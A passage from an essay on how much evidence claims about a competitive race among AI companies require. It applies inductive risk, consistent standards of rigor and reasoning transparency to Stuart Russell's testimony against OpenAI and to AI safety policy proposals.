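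How much argument the claim needs depends at least as much on the decision that rests on it. A historian who mentions the race while describing the launch of ChatGPT hardly relies on the third claim. Proposals to regulate the companies can rely on it much more. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that audits can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but that each company still gains just as much from speeding up. If rivals really do set the pace, the Accord leaves much of the problem unsolved. In Gan's model, removing the contest for the commercial prize, before changing anything else, closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Anyone who wants to replace the Accord with limits on everyone's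 speed therefore relies heavily on the third claim, and in Gan's case also on a fitted number for the value of a head start.

How much argument the claim needs also depends on whether readers dispute it, and which version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way, but they were arguing mainly about countries. Few critics deny that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so naming the companies and what they compete for can remove much of the disagreement in half a sentence.

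### How bad would a mistake be?

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the amount of evidence people need depends on the harm a mistake would do. A scientist should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but can be much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. No hypothesis is ever completely proved, so somebody always has to decide how much evidence is enough, which Rudner considered a value judgment. Philosophers call the danger of deciding wrongly inductive risk.

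With a claim about racing, people can make a costly mistake in either direction. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on the claim if it is false, $M$ the cost of failing to act if it is true, and $p$ the probability that it is true. Acting is better on average when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Two proposals, with invented values for $F$ and $M$, show how the threshold can vary. The first would put outside evaluators inside every frontier company, because competition reduces safety effort. If that claim is false, the evaluators waste some money ($F = 1$), and if it is true, going without them is dangerous ($M = 9$), so the threshold is 10%. The second would exempt AI companies from antitrust law so they could agree to slow down together, because none can slow down alone. If that claim is false, the exemption could let them fix prices for no benefit ($F = 6$), and if it is true, going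 without the exemption does somewhat less harm ($M = 4$), so the threshold is 60%.

A reader who gives each claim a 55% chance should support the evaluators and oppose the exemption, but should want a much longer argument about the exemption. A paragraph is enough for the evaluators because hardly any new evidence would bring 55% below the 10% threshold for supporting them. But one good document could push it above the 60% threshold for supporting the exemption. High stakes alone therefore don't always call for a long argument. A long argument is most useful when the probability is close to the threshold and a mistake would be serious.

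A common objection to Rudner is that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, and so faces the same choice again. That reply isn't very convincing, because someone can believe a thing to a certain degree without first accepting a hypothesis about that degree. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) grants that critics were right about his argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. This seems right for experts like Russell, because an expert who has to choose between calling incentives "strong" and "very strong" is partly judging which mistake would be worse for the audience to make.

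### The same standard for both sides

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler. Whenever a rancher catches him, he argues that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow isn't the one the rancher bought. But when he puts money in the bank, he expects the banker to recognize him the next day. Alexander also imagines a "Science Czar" who rejects study after study that favors the minimum wage, each time for a respectable reason, then accepts a weak result from six restaurants because it points the other way. Alexander accepts both strict and relaxed standards, but objects to being strict only about unwelcome conclusions.

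OpenAI's motion against Russell is a plausible example of a double standard. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and dismissed his views as "speculative" and "alarmist", although it expresses concern about a race in its own charter. The charter is an imperfect comparison, because it concerns how AGI development might end, while Russell's opinion is about present incentives. OpenAI's argument at trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind is a closer comparison. Anyone who accepts that argument on the word of OpenAI's executives can't reasonably insist on a market study before hearing Russell. However, a double standard on OpenAI's part doesn't make Russell's evidence stronger.

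People who believe in the race can make the same mistake. Someone might accept a one-sentence argument that competition makes companies cut safety tests, yet insist on controlled experiments before considering that it might make products more reliable. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum did better by presenting the opposite argument as only a possibility.

### Telling readers what the support is

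Most writers can't make a full case for everything they say, but they can tell readers how much support each statement has. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called this "reasoning transparency". He started from the question of how far readers should change their minds in response to a document. He described a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has 125 endnotes, as an extreme model, but said that this much work probably isn't worthwhile for most analysts.

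His suggestions that take less effort work well for claims about racing. In a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote "It is widely believed, and seems likely" that good sleep matters, so readers could tell that he hadn't reviewed the research because the point wasn't central. Elsewhere he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". When a view rests on many undocumented conversations, he recommends saying so and not trying to be highly convincing. Russell could have done the same with the conversations he described in his deposition.

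Muehlhauser was more precise about important claims. In the main text of the insomnia report, he called his list of about 70 research reviews "fairly complete", and in a footnote he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five that met certain conditions. A writer on AI could likewise say "rivals affect launch dates" in the text and add in a note, "I am 70% confident that at least two of the five largest companies moved a launch by a week or more this year because of a rival."

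Phrases like "widely believed" are honest when first used, but the next writer may cite the belief as a finding. They work only if readers notice that they describe a belief and infer nothing more.

### The claim at three lengths

The third claim, that rivals make AI companies faster, is a good one to write out, because readers are likely to accept it and it is hard to prove. In one sentence:

> Competition appears to make AI companies move faster. In 2019, Microsoft's chief executive forwarded a warning about Google's lead to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, according to emails released in an antitrust case.

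A sentence citing one decision from 2019 is enough when the claim is background and the writer's conclusion would hold without it. Citing a real decision is better than citing another article that repeats the claim. The sentence is not enough when the writer draws a conclusion from it, because a single decision can't support a general claim about the whole industry. It also gives readers who think customers set the pace no reason to change their minds.

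In one paragraph:

Frontier AI companies probably develop AI faster than they would without close rivals, though nobody has measured by how much. In 2019, Microsoft's technology chief warned that the company was years behind Google in machine learning, and its chief executive forwarded the warning to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. In December 2025, *The Verge* reported that OpenAI had moved a model's launch forward because of Google. Companies have reason to hurry because customers who can switch easily soon leave for newer models. The main doubt is whether companies would have hurried anyway to meet demand. They can also move a launch date without speeding up research. Whether they tested their models less and whether they could have slowed down alone are separate questions.

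The paragraph contains data, a warrant, a qualifier ("probably") and a rebuttal. It leaves out Angelopoulos's remark about OpenAI and Anthropic because two documented decisions are more useful here than a third item that is only an expectation. This length suits an opinion article or a policy brief in which the claim is one reason among several. It is too short if the recommendation depends mainly on the claim, or if readers need to know how much faster the companies move. The paragraph would also be inadequate if both examples came from the same leak.

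An expert report needs most of the following:

1. **The exact claim.** Name the companies and the period, and specify whether "faster" means research, training or launches.
2. **The answer and the author's confidence in it,** with the two or three pieces of evidence that matter most.
3. **The author's position.** Give relevant experience, fees, funding and any views stated in public before the work began.
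4. **A table of decisions.** For each one, give the planned date, the actual date, the reasons people gave at the time and the original source. Several articles about one decision share a row.
5. **The warrant and its backing.** Explain why a rival's progress would change these decisions, with evidence on how fast customers leave.
6. **Other explanations,** including demand, late chips and founders who simply want to build AGI, and the evidence that would favor each.
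7. **Evidence against the claim,** such as delays that no incident forced, held to the same standard as the rest.
8. **Formal models,** if the author uses any, with their inputs and what happens when those inputs change.
9. **Private conversations,** with dates, roles and the questions asked, and a note of what the author can't share.
10. **What would change the author's mind.**

A report like this is worth the effort when a court, regulator or legislature will base a high-stakes decision largely on the claim and the evidence could plausibly change that decision. Even a 200-page report can be inadequate. Muehlhauser criticized his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for failing to make clear that randomized trials had mattered most to his conclusion. A report on AI companies has the same fault if readers can't tell whether its conclusion depends on ten decisions or on one email. It also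 fails if the author lists decades of experience without explaining how that experience supports the conclusion, an explanation the judge did not require of Russell. And if a legislature is considering the antitrust exemption, even an excellent report on the third claim addresses the wrong question, because the exemption depends on whether companies can slow down alone.
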